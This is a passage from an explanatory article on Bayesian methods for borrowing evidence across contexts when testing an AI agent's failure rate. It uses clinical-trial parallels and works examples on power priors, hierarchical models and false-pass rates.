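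Analysts still have to choose w even if they give it a prior of its own. *WOW* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proved that only the mean of that prior affects the result, so a uniform prior on w is the same as fixing it at 50%.

The table below compares these methods for different numbers of agent failures. The normalized power prior has a uniform prior on the weight. The mixture starts with w at 50%, and its vague prior is uniform.

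| Agent failures in 50 | No borrowing | Normalized power prior | Empirical Bayes | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 99% | above 99.9999% | 99% |
| 1 | 45% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 20% | 93% | 42% | 84% |
| 3 | 7% | 81% | 14% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 23% | 1% | 2% |

*Probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3%*

All three methods would let the company deploy after 0 or 1 failures and prevent it from deploying after 2 or more. But they differ widely in how close they make the decision, and the normalized power prior reduces the weight of the support tests most slowly as failures increase.

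Commensurate priors give each context its own failure rate and make the agent's rate vary around the support assistant's. A precision parameter, one divided by the variance, controls how close the two rates must be. Chen and colleagues describe a version whose prior combines a "spike" at a precision of about 200 with a "slab" of much lower values. On the log-odds scale, a precision of 200 means that the two rates typically differ by about 7%, and a precision of 1 means a typical difference of a factor of nearly 3. If the company gave these two values equal probability, the chance that the agent meets the limit would be about 82%. It would be almost 100% with the high precision alone and about 69% with the low one alone.

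An advantage of this approach for AI contexts is that the agent has its own failure rate, so the company can centre the prior on a higher rate than the support assistant's if it expects agents to fail more often. But a single pair of contexts provides as little information about the precision as about a discount weight. Chen and colleagues add that the size of the precision is hard to interpret because it depends on how the analyst sets up the model.

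Some methods use the new data to adjust the mixture's starting weight. Chen and colleagues classify this as a form of empirical Bayes. These methods can also borrow too much from the earlier data. Zhou and colleagues constructed an example in which 46.6% of treated patients and 43.5% of control patients responded, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). Only 40% of earlier control patients had responded. Two adaptive mixtures and one with a fixed weight all gave these earlier patients enough influence to make the difference significant.

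Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a gate that the old data must pass before the analyst uses any mixture. The analyst compares full borrowing with no borrowing on WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data (lower is better), and leaves the old data out if WAIC is lower without borrowing. For the agent's 2 failures, WAIC is 19.3 with full borrowing and 19.5 without, so the support tests narrowly pass. With 3 failures, the values would be 28.2 and 25.5, and the analyst would leave the support tests out. The gate can catch a serious conflict, but with 50 tests and a low failure rate, a difference of one failure can change whether the old data pass.

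### When nothing goes wrong in a few tests

Dynamic borrowing is least reliable when failures are rare, because a clean set of tests looks like agreement but provides very little evidence. By the rule of three, if a system passes all n of its tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the failure rate θ at which the system would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

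For 50 agent tests with no failures, the upper bound is about 6%, twice the company's limit. An agent that fails 4% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all 50 and a 40% chance of failing at most once. In either case, the company would approve it under all three methods in the table.

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, one unacceptable (p₁) and one acceptable (p₀). After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate change by a factor of

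((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

With rates of 3% and 1%, 50 clean tests favour the 1% rate by a factor of 2.8. A factor of 10 would take 113 clean tests, or about 1,150 if both rates were ten times lower.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who must decide whether a system's failure rate is 1% or half that. The regulator initially thinks the two rates are equally likely, and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Choosing the lower rate then requires 915 tests without a failure. If the higher rate is 0.1% instead, the number is 9,204, and for 0.01% it is 92,097.

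A clean result can still be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 tests and an unacceptable failure rate of 1%, Kaur finds that it carries 1.4 times as much evidence, because a system failing at that rate should have failed at least once. When the unacceptable rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure carries more.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, APIsec Research Labs, also argues that skilled attempts to make a system fail can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed set of prompts. That conclusion suits a security company, and the figures behind it are illustrative, not measured. The calculations about clean results, however, are simple enough for anyone to check.

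The agent tests can reveal a difference between the contexts only if they can reveal failures. Suppose the company worries about an agent deleting a customer's records, and this has never happened in 2,000 support tests or 50 agent tests. Because the two sets of results agree perfectly, empirical Bayes pools all the tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the deletion rate. The agent's tests alone give a bound of 5.7%. An agent that deletes records in 1% of its tasks would still complete 50 tests without deleting any 61% of the time. If the support assistant has no access to the records, the agreement provides no information about the agent.

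## Borrowing among several contexts at once

With results from several contexts instead of two, the company can measure how much failure rates vary between contexts and use that variation to decide how much to borrow. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the contexts' failure rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates its centre and width from the data.

The model assumes that the contexts are exchangeable, meaning that there is no known reason beforehand to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends that drug companies justify this assumption in detail, because borrowing can lead to wrong conclusions when the assumption is false. The AI company would have trouble justifying it for an agent that can open files.

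### How the spread determines the borrowing

Suppose the company has also tested the model 1,000 times each as a sales assistant, a translator and a document search tool. A convenient hierarchical model for pass/fail tests draws each context's failure rate from a Beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. If x of n tests in a context failed, the estimate for that context is

(x + νμ) / (n + ν)

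The strength ν works like a borrowed sample size. It adds ν imaginary tests, which fail at the average rate μ, to each context's own results. The true failure rates have mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), so a high ν means that the contexts have similar failure rates.

The company can estimate μ and ν by finding the values that make the five sets of results most probable. These are a mean of about 1.2% and a strength of roughly 500 tests, which means that failure rates typically differ from the mean by about half a percentage point.

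| Context | Failures | Tests | Observed failure rate | Estimate after borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Sales | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Translation | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Document search | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Agent | 2 | 50 | 4.0% | 1.5% |

The estimates for the four contexts with many tests hardly change, but the agent's estimated failure rate falls from 4.0% to 1.5%. The agent now looks safer than document search, although it failed twice as often in its tests. Its failure rate now has a 99% probability of being below 3%, so the company could deploy it. If the agent really fails 4% of the time, the model has lowered the estimate much too far and produced a false pass.

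The calculation is correct. Four contexts have failure rates of 2% or less and the fifth has had only 50 tests, so the model treats most of the agent's excess failures as chance. That would be reasonable if the company had picked the agent at random from a large collection of similar uses.

The estimated strength of 500 is also very uncertain. The next table shows how well the five results fit other strengths, using the best mean for each and treating both values as known:

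| Strength ν | Fit relative to the best | Estimate for the agent | Probability that the agent's rate is below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.4% | 72% |
| 200 | 0.69 | 1.9% | 90% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.3% | above 99.9% |
| Unlimited (full pooling) | 0.25 | 1.1% | near certainty |

The company can deploy at a strength of 300 but not at 200, and 5,050 tests barely distinguish between the two. Even full pooling fits only four times worse than the best value.

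More tests in the same five contexts would not help much. Even if the company knew all five true failure rates exactly, and such rates followed a normal distribution, the upper end of a 95% interval for the right borrowed sample size would be 23 times the lower end. With 20 contexts, it would be 3.7 times. The number of contexts limits what the company can learn about the spread of failure rates, and few companies have 20 comparable deployments with good safety tests.

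### One common strength or a weight for each pair

A hierarchical model implies a set of power-prior weights. Under a normal approximation with a strength of 500, the agent borrows about 370 tests from the other four contexts. The total is below 500 because the average failure rate is itself uncertain. About 105 tests come from customer support and 88 from each of the other three contexts, so the discount weight is about 0.05 for support and 0.09 for the others. Support gets a lower weight because its additional tests mostly measure how the model behaves in support, not how much contexts differ.

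With separate power priors, the company would choose these weights itself. It would need four weights for the agent, or 20 if every context borrowed from every other. But it could use what it knows about particular pairs of contexts. Document search involves opening files, so the company might borrow 200 tests from it at a weight of 0.2 and nothing from the rest. The probability that the agent meets the limit would then be 63% instead of 99%.

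However, if the company chooses the four weights itself, it has four opportunities to reach the answer it wants. If it estimates each weight separately from the data, each estimate again relies on a single difference between contexts. The hierarchical model uses all the differences together, but it assumes that they are of the same kind.

*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* describes multisource exchangeability models, which consider every combination of sources that could match the target. With four sources there are 16 combinations, from none to all four. The analyst estimates the target under each combination and averages the estimates, giving more weight to combinations that fit the data. This also produces a probability that each source matches. The review recommends reporting borrowing source by source, because methods that reach similar overall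 estimates can rely on different sources. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* instead bases borrowing on how far the distributions for different patient groups diverge.

### Five cancers with the same mutation

Cancer researchers face the same choice in basket trials, which test one drug in several cancers (the "baskets") that share a genetic mutation. Many baskets are small because the mutation is rare in most cancers, so borrowing between them is attractive. In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013) compared running an independent trial in each group with running a single trial and analysing it with a hierarchical model.

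The shared mutation is the argument for treating the baskets as exchangeable. About half of melanomas carry a mutation called BRAF V600, which keeps a growth signal switched on. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein and shrinks the tumours of about half the melanoma patients who have the mutation. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, tested whether it would also work in other cancers with the mutation. They treated 122 patients at 23 centres:

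| Cancer and treatment | Patients assessed | Patients who responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis (rare blood-cell disorders) | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Bile duct cancer | 8 | 1 | 12% |
| Colorectal cancer, vemurafenib alone | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Colorectal cancer, vemurafenib and cetuximab | 26 | 1 | 4% |

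None of the colorectal tumours responded to the drug, although they had the same mutation. Laboratory work suggested why. According to *Strategies for Overcoming Resistance in Tumours Harboring BRAF Mutations*, blocking the mutated protein in these tumours strongly activates another protein, EGFR, which turns the growth signal back on. A test for the BRAF mutation does not detect this feedback.

Hyman and colleagues changed the trial to add cetuximab, a drug that blocks EGFR. Tumours shrank in about half of the patients who took both drugs, but only one patient's shrank enough to count as a response. Nearly half had already received a drug of the same type, which may have reduced the effect. Knowing a plausible cause of the difference therefore did not immediately lead to results in colorectal cancer like those in the other cancers. Hyman and colleagues concluded that the mutation is a useful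 target in some cancers but not all, and that doctors still need to consider where a tumour started.

Applying the Beta model to the five groups that received vemurafenib alone shows that borrowing can improve some estimates and worsen others. The best-fitting prior carries the weight of about 10 patients. It lowers the estimated response rate for lung cancer from 42% to 37%, and *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a rate of 37.1% in the expanded lung group of 62 patients. But it also raises the colorectal estimate from 0 to 13%, although evidence from biology and an earlier trial suggested that the drug does little on its own for these patients.

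The response rates alone would not have settled whether to borrow, because the five results are less than twice as probable under the best-fitting spread of rates as under a single rate of 29% for all five groups. Someone who saw only the numbers could have defended pooling a group with no responses with one in which 42% responded.

### Too few groups to judge their own similarity

*Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* (Freidlin and Korn, 2013) used simulations to test whether hierarchical models can determine from the outcomes when borrowing is appropriate. It found that the models did not work well in trials of this size because the outcomes contained too little information. The models produced substantially more false positives in trials with ten or fewer groups, because groups in which the drug worked raised the estimates for groups in which it did not.

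*Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) describes the same problem and notes that exchangeability often fails in practice. In another basket trial, for instance, the tumours shared a different marker, HER2, but their response rates to a pair of drugs varied greatly.

For a safety decision, the equivalent error is passing the system in a context where it is unsafe. The company gets no warning of this error if that context has too few tests to show that it differs from the others.

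Freidlin and Korn still suggested that simple pooling may be useful if there is a strong reason to expect the drug to work equally well in all groups. This bases the decision on scientific knowledge rather than on a handful of results. The vemurafenib trial shows the weakness of this advice, since a shared mutation seemed like a strong reason to expect similar results across cancers, but the drug worked less well in colorectal cancer.

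### Letting one group stand apart

One response is to drop the requirement that every group belong with the others. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed such a model in 2016, the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model (EXNEX), which works much like a robust mixture prior for each group. With some probability, the group's true rate comes from the common distribution, and otherwise the group has a vague prior of its own. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025) note in *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* that analysts often set this probability at 50% for every group because they know little about which groups belong together.

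Applied to the company's five contexts, with the common distribution held at a strength of 500 and the agent's own prior centred on 3%, the two failures raise the probability that the agent belongs with the others from 50% to about 70%. The probability that its failure rate is below 3% is 99% if it belongs and 43% if it stands apart, or about 82% overall. The company could not deploy. (The 43% is higher than the 20% from the agent's tests alone because the vague prior that EXNEX uses gives less probability to high failure rates than a uniform prior does.)

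With five failures in the 50 tests, the probability that the agent belongs would drop to about 5%. Like the robust mixture, EXNEX protects much better against an outlier that fails often than against one that has so far failed only twice. The starting probability of 50% is also a substantive claim about the agent, even if analysts choose it because they have no opinion.

After Hyman and colleagues' trial of vemurafenib, the MyPathway trial also tested the drug and included three of the same cancers, but it appears not to have used the earlier results. Daniells and colleagues combined EXNEX with a power prior, so that the estimate for a cancer that differs from the others can still borrow from earlier patients with the same cancer, at a discount. In simulations, this made estimates more precise and real effects easier to detect, with about the same error rates as ordinary EXNEX. Some other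 ways of adding the old data produced more false positives when the groups differed.

For the company, this suggests borrowing from an earlier version of the agent rather than today's support assistant. The earlier version would at least have had access to files, but the company would still have to discount that version's results for changes in the model.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

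AI evaluators already use hierarchical models, mainly to estimate how capable a system is. Luettgau and colleagues used their HiBayES framework to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They treated the two success rates, measured in log-odds, as draws from a common distribution. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw averages, because each area had so many questions that the other area's results had little effect on its estimate.

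The prior on the spread matters much more with less data. In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, under which success rates in different areas are likely to be very similar, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8 on the same log-odds scale. If the company's contexts had a spread of 0.1 around a failure rate of 1.2%, the matching strength would be more than 8,000 tests, so the agent's 50 tests would hardly count. Neuenschwander and colleagues' version of EXNEX used a scale of 1, and a spread of 1 would give a matching strength of only about 84 tests. HiBayES demonstrated a method on large benchmarks and did not recommend a prior for rare failures, but anyone who copied its prior for that purpose would borrow very heavily.

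A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored how the questions were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they were not. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model gave the most stable results. Its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a method that resamples whole groups of questions. This stability is useful when each agent run is expensive, but an estimate that borrows heavily from other contexts stays stable even if it is inaccurate for an unusual one.

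Other evaluators borrow among questions within a test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes the US standards agency's publication NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST estimated the latter by fitting a hierarchical model to 22 AI models' results on three benchmarks. The hierarchical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task, but they were more consistent on each table question.

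NIST assumes the benchmark questions are representative of the wider population. This kind of analysis could show the company how the support assistant would handle more support requests, but not how the agent would behave.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly distinguish, for agents, between scenarios, particular instances of each scenario, and repeated runs of the same instance. If the company's 50 agent tests were ten runs each of five tasks, they would provide a lot of evidence about how consistently the agent handles those five tasks and much less about how often it fails on others.

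### Weighting by use and borrowing within domains

The framework closest to the company's problem is HIP-LLM. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) present it in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. It adapts methods that engineers use to assess software reliability. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, then weights each subdomain by how often users are expected to need it. Engineers call these weights an operational profile.

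The weights can matter more than the statistics. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If 10% of its use resembles the harder test, its overall success rate is about 87%, but if 90% does, the rate is about 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the rate only from 89% to 85%.

Like pooling, usage weights can hide the problem the company cares about. If 90% of the model's tasks were support requests with a 1% failure rate and 10% were agent tasks with a 4% failure rate, the weighted average would be 1.3%, well below the 3% limit.

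HIP-LLM borrows between subdomains of the same domain but not between domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding in Python and coding in C++ draw on shared skills, whereas failures at coding are weak evidence about failures at law. In the example above, HiBayES put coding and reasoning under one distribution. HIP-LLM leaves the grouping to the user, who can combine two related domains into a larger one.

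The outcome for the company may depend on how the contexts are grouped. The agent uses the same model as the support assistant, but it shares file access with the coding assistant, which failed 12 of its 400 tests. Borrowing 100 tests from coding instead of from support lowers the probability that the agent meets the limit from 67% to 30%.

If the company put only coding and the agent in one domain, it would again have only two contexts to compare. *Design and analysis of umbrella trials* notes that estimating the variability may not be practical with only two groups, and suggests using expert opinion to set the weights instead. HIP-LLM's experiments had two subdomains in each domain, and the HiBayES example had two domains, so in both the prior largely determined how much the model borrowed.

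HIP-LLM deals with this openly by using a range of priors and reporting the range of answers. If the company considered strengths from 100 to 500 plausible for its original five contexts, it would report a probability between 72% and 99% that the agent meets the limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the lower end for cautious decisions, and here that would rule out deployment. The company could still get the answer it wanted by choosing a narrow range, but a reviewer would see which strengths it had excluded.

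Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES on simulated data for which they knew the true success rate, 58.6%. The simulation had two domains with two subdomains each, and between 100 and 1,000 tests per subdomain. With the correct usage weights, the results were:

| Method | Estimated success rate | Error in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Beta models, no borrowing | 57.8% | 0.8 | 54.9% to 60.6% |
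| HiBayES | 57.5% | 1.1 | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 0.4 to 1.2 | 54.5% to 61.0% |

The comparison does not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate. Its range includes the HiBayES estimate, and the simple models that borrowed nothing did slightly better than HiBayES. All three intervals contain the true rate, and the estimates differ by much less than the width of the intervals. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

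The results with ten times as many tests are less reliable. With the correct weights, HIP-LLM's reported medians run from 57.8% to 58.0%, but its reported 90% interval starts at 58.3%. A median cannot lie outside its own interval, so at least some of these figures must be wrong. The paper also describes HiBayES as using uniform priors, although the half-normal prior in the coding and reasoning example is far from uniform.

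HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that one task's outcome does not affect the next. These assumptions fit a benchmark, and perhaps a support assistant that keeps no memory between conversations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need a different kind of model. An agent that works in the same company files every day may well need one, because a file it damages on Monday can cause another failure on Tuesday.

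## Testing the decision rule before relying on it

A weight can look reasonable and still produce a rule that passes unsafe agents most of the time. The company can check for this before it runs any agent tests. It can assume a true failure rate, calculate how often an agent with that rate would pass, and repeat the calculation for other rates. Statisticians call the results the rule's operating characteristics.

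### How often an unsafe agent would pass

For each possible number of failures in 50 tests, the company works out whether the rule would pass the agent, that is, whether the probability of a failure rate below 3% would reach 95%. It then adds up the chances of all the results that pass. If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, x) × θ^x × (1 − θ)^(50 − x)

The sum includes every number of failures x at which the system passes, and C(50, x) is the number of ways to choose x tests out of 50.

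| Weight | Failures allowed | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.05 | cannot pass | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | none | 61% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | up to 2 | 99% | 92% | 81% | 68% | 54% | 11% |
| 1 | up to 28 | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0, with 98 tests | none | 37% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 0.7% | near 0% |

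*Chance of passing, by the agent's true failure rate*

At a weight of 0.15, an agent that fails 5% of the time passes more often than not. At full weight, even an agent that fails half of its tasks would pass 84% of the time. False passes can exceed 5% because the 95% in the company's rule is how confident the company should be after the tests if its prior is right. The table instead shows how often an agent with a particular failure rate passes, whatever the company believed. When the company borrows nothing and runs 98 tests, an agent at the 3% limit passes 5% of the time, so the two figures nearly agree.

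The values in the table jump because 50 tests can produce only a few low failure counts. At a weight of 0.05, even a result with no failures gives a probability of only 94.3%, so nothing passes. Results with no failures start to pass at a weight of about 0.056, results with one failure just above 0.10, and results with two at 0.147. Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.11 therefore lets results with one failure pass, which raises the false-pass rate at a true failure rate of 5% from 8% to 28%.

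*Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) uses sums of this kind to calculate error rates for drug trials, then divides the chance of approving a drug that works by the chance of approving one that doesn't. For agents with failure rates of 1% and 5%, the equivalent ratio is 7.9 at a weight of 0.10, 1.8 at 0.15 and about 1 at full weight. A ratio near 1 means that passing the tests provides almost no information about which failure rate the company's agent has.

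The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If they are not, the company can simulate the whole procedure by generating thousands of sets of results and counting how many pass. Suppose the 50 tests are ten runs each of five tasks, and the agent always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the rest. Its chance of a clean result is then 77%, rather than the 8% it would be with independent tests, because the result depends only on whether any of the five tasks is one the agent fails.

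### Why borrowing cannot reduce both kinds of error

The type I error rate is the chance of passing something that should fail, and power is the chance of passing something that should pass. A higher weight raises both in the company's table. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proved that in many common kinds of trial, including those with pass/fail results, no method of borrowing can increase power without raising the type I error rate above what it would be without borrowing.

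The proof relies on the old results being fixed once the new trial begins. Any borrowing method therefore amounts to a list of new results that lead to a pass. At a weight of 0.15, the company's list is zero, one or two failures. The company could get the same list without borrowing if it required only a 15% probability that the agent meets the limit. Without the support tests, two failures give a probability of 20%, and three give 7%.

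The best list of passing results always starts with the fewest failures. A clean result is 2.8 times as likely at a failure rate of 1% as at 3%, a single failure is 0.9 times as likely, and two failures are 0.3 times as likely. Allowing a second failure passes another 8% of the agents that fail 1% of the time, but also another 26% of those at the 3% limit. No other list with the same type I error rate passes more of the safe agents, so borrowing can at best match a looser test that doesn't borrow.

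Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give the example of a trial in 40 children, where a drug is of interest only if more than 20% respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded. The power in this table is the chance of success if 30% of children truly respond:

| Method | Responders needed | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with a weight of 0.5 | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
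| Empirical Bayes weight | 11 | 16% | 69% |

With the fixed weight, raising the required probability from 95% to 97% brings the number back to 13, which removes both the extra errors and the extra power.

This limit also applies to dynamic borrowing, which borrows less when the new results conflict with the old ones, because chance affects which results appear to conflict. The normalized power prior, empirical Bayes and the robust mixture all allowed the company's agent at most one failure to pass, so they are identical as decision rules. Each passes 91% of agents that fail 1% of the time and 28% of those that fail 5% of the time. A badly designed dynamic method can even do worse than an ordinary test. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues constructed one that borrows only when the two response rates match exactly. With its threshold set to control type I errors, it would approve the drug after 12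 responses but reject it after 13.

If the company wanted an agent whose failure rate is at the 3% limit to pass no more than 5% of the time, 50 agent tests would be too few, because such an agent would pass 22% of the time even if the rule allowed no failures. The company would need 208 agent tests to allow two failures, and an agent with a 1% failure rate would then pass 65% of the time. Running more agent tests can reduce both kinds of error, but borrowing more cannot.

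The effect of borrowing also depends on whether the old results were good or bad. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) notes that an optimistic prior raises power and the type I error rate, while a pessimistic one lowers both. If the support assistant had failed often, borrowing its results would have made false passes rarer.

### A comparison of methods for European regulators

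The European Medicines Agency wanted to know whether any borrowing method has more power than a test that simply accepts more false positives. Quinten Health's *Study of Operating Characteristics of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (2025) therefore compared each method with an ordinary test that had the same type I error rate.

*Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions* (Kopp-Schneider, 2025) shows why this comparison is fair. In an example trial, the ordinary test had a type I error rate of 2.5% and a power of 78%. Borrowing raised the type I error rate to as much as 4.7%. Allowing the ordinary test the same 4.7% raised its power to 86% without borrowing. If we had compared borrowing with the original test, we would have attributed to borrowing a gain in power that the ordinary test could achieve with a looser threshold.

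Quinten Health based its simulations on six real drugs, including treatments for asthma, lupus and multiple sclerosis, and ran up to 10,000 simulated trials per scenario. It varied the size of the new trial and the difference between the old and new treatment effects. Borrowing increased type I errors in the vast majority of scenarios, and no method had more power than the ordinary test at the same error rate. A few scenarios seemed to show a gain in power, even though some of the methods borrowed no old data in them. The researchers traced these gains to an approximation in their calculation for the ordinary test. When they replaced it with a simulation for one of the drugs, most of the gains disappeared.

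A power prior with a fixed weight was among the best methods when compared at the same type I error rate, and it often gave more accurate estimates than the robust mixture. Empirical Bayes did worse, as did methods that first test whether the two data sets differ and pool them if they find no difference. These results are a good reason for the company to prefer a simple fixed weight that reviewers can understand.

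The study also found that borrowing made the estimated effect more accurate when the old and new effects were close enough, even though it didn't improve the trade-off between errors in the decision. The simulations covered common outcomes such as asthma attacks and relapses, mostly with normal approximations, so they are weaker evidence about how the methods rank when failures are as rare as 1%. The proof about power applies there too.

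### Averaging errors over plausible failure rates

Many Bayesians consider the type I error rate the wrong standard for a method that borrows from old data. Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the classical type I error*, note that designs with informative priors cannot strictly control it and that other measures may be more appropriate. Röver (2025), in *Calibrated borrowing*, objects to calculations that fix the old results and then vary the true value independently of them. Such a calculation gives the long-run error if the old data kept indicating one value while the truth was another, and Röver replies that in that case "your model would be wrong anyway."

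Röver recommends averaging performance over the true values the analyst considers plausible. In a simple example with a normal prior, a 95% interval contains the true value 96.1% of the time if that value is at the centre of the prior, but only 85.6% of the time if it is three standard deviations away. The average over the prior is exactly 95%, but it falls to 91.4% if the true values are spread twice as widely as under the prior.

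A decision rule can be judged by the share of its passes that go to unsafe agents. Arjas and Gasbarra (2023), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, call this measure the false discovery probability and propose it as a replacement for the type I error rate. If a company passes an agent only when the probability that its failure rate is unsafe is below 5%, the share of false passes will also be below 5%, provided that the true failure rates follow the company's prior. Arjas and Gasbarra would have regulators approve the prior used to declare a trial successful and let the sponsor choose another for deciding when to give up. An AI company could have its safety reviewers, rather than its product team, choose the prior for the decision to deploy.

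The FDA's draft guidance accepts both approaches, but for different trials. If a company sets its success criterion to control type I errors, the FDA asks for the type I error rate and the power. If the company and the FDA agree that controlling type I errors isn't necessary, as may happen when the prior contains borrowed data, the company instead calculates averages over a prior, including the chance of success and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct.

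The FDA distinguishes between the analysis prior, which the company uses to analyse its results, and the design prior, from which it draws the assumed true values when testing the rule. If the two are the same, the test assumes that the company's analysis prior is correct. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends testing with several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. The FDA also asks for simulations in which the borrowed and new data conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new patients.

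Three design priors give very different results for the company:

| Assumed distribution of the agent's failure rate | Chance that it is above 3% | Weight 0.10: pass (unsafe among them) | Weight 0.15: pass (unsafe among them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 298), the company's own prior at 0.15 | 1.9% | 54% (0.6%) | 96% (1.5%) |
| Beta(2, 98), with a mean of 2% | 20% | 44% (6%) | 89% (15%) |
| Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5% | 56% | 28% (12%) | 63% (33%) |

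If the company's own prior is right, 1.5% of the agents that pass at a weight of 0.15 are unsafe, only slightly below the 1.9% implied by the prior alone. If agents instead fail 5% of the time on average, a third of those that pass are unsafe.

Röver is right that a false-pass rate at one assumed value doesn't tell the company how often it will make mistakes. A high false-pass rate for agents that fail 10% of the time matters little if such agents are almost impossible. But if the agent does fail that often, the company's model is wrong, and the company runs safety tests partly to find that out. It should therefore report both the averages and the false-pass rates at individual values. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that borrowing improves the final decision if the old data are reliable and consistent with the new setting, and that the key question is whether to trust those data.

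### When a false pass costs more than a delay

Deploying an unsafe agent is usually worse than delaying a safe one. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs*, interpret the decision threshold as a ratio of these costs. To minimise the expected cost, the company should deploy only if

P(unsafe) < cost of a delay / (cost of a delay + cost of a false pass)

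The company's 95% rule allows a 5% chance that the agent is unsafe, which makes sense if a false pass is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the ratio in Kaur's example of a regulator, the company should require about 99%. At a weight of 0.15, the agent would then pass only if it had no failures in the test, and the chance of wrongly passing an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would fall from 54% to 8%.

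A stricter threshold still depends on the prior, so the company should also compare the expected costs under a belief that it didn't use to set the weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent fails 1% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails 5% of the time. Counting an unnecessary delay as a cost of 1, the expected costs are:

| Rule for 50 tests | A false pass costs 19 | A false pass costs 100 |
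|---|---|---|
| Never pass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass with no failures | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Pass with up to 1 failure | 0.61 | 2.87 |
| Pass with up to 2 failures | 1.04 | 5.42 |

Allowing two failures, as the company does at a weight of 0.15, is worse than refusing every agent, even at the lower cost. That rule would be the best of these only if the chance of a 5% failure rate were below about 1.5%. At the higher cost, 50 tests are too few to justify deploying any agent, so the company would have to run more.

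These figures depend on costs and probabilities that people may dispute. A company that can't agree on them could limit the rate of false passes instead. Calderazzo and colleagues developed a method for trials that borrow control patients, which uses the borrowed data in full only while the type I error rate stays below a limit chosen in advance. The company might require that an agent with a 5% failure rate pass no more than 10% of the time. With 50 tests, it could then deploy the agent only if none failed, whatever weight it had chosen.

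### What the company should report

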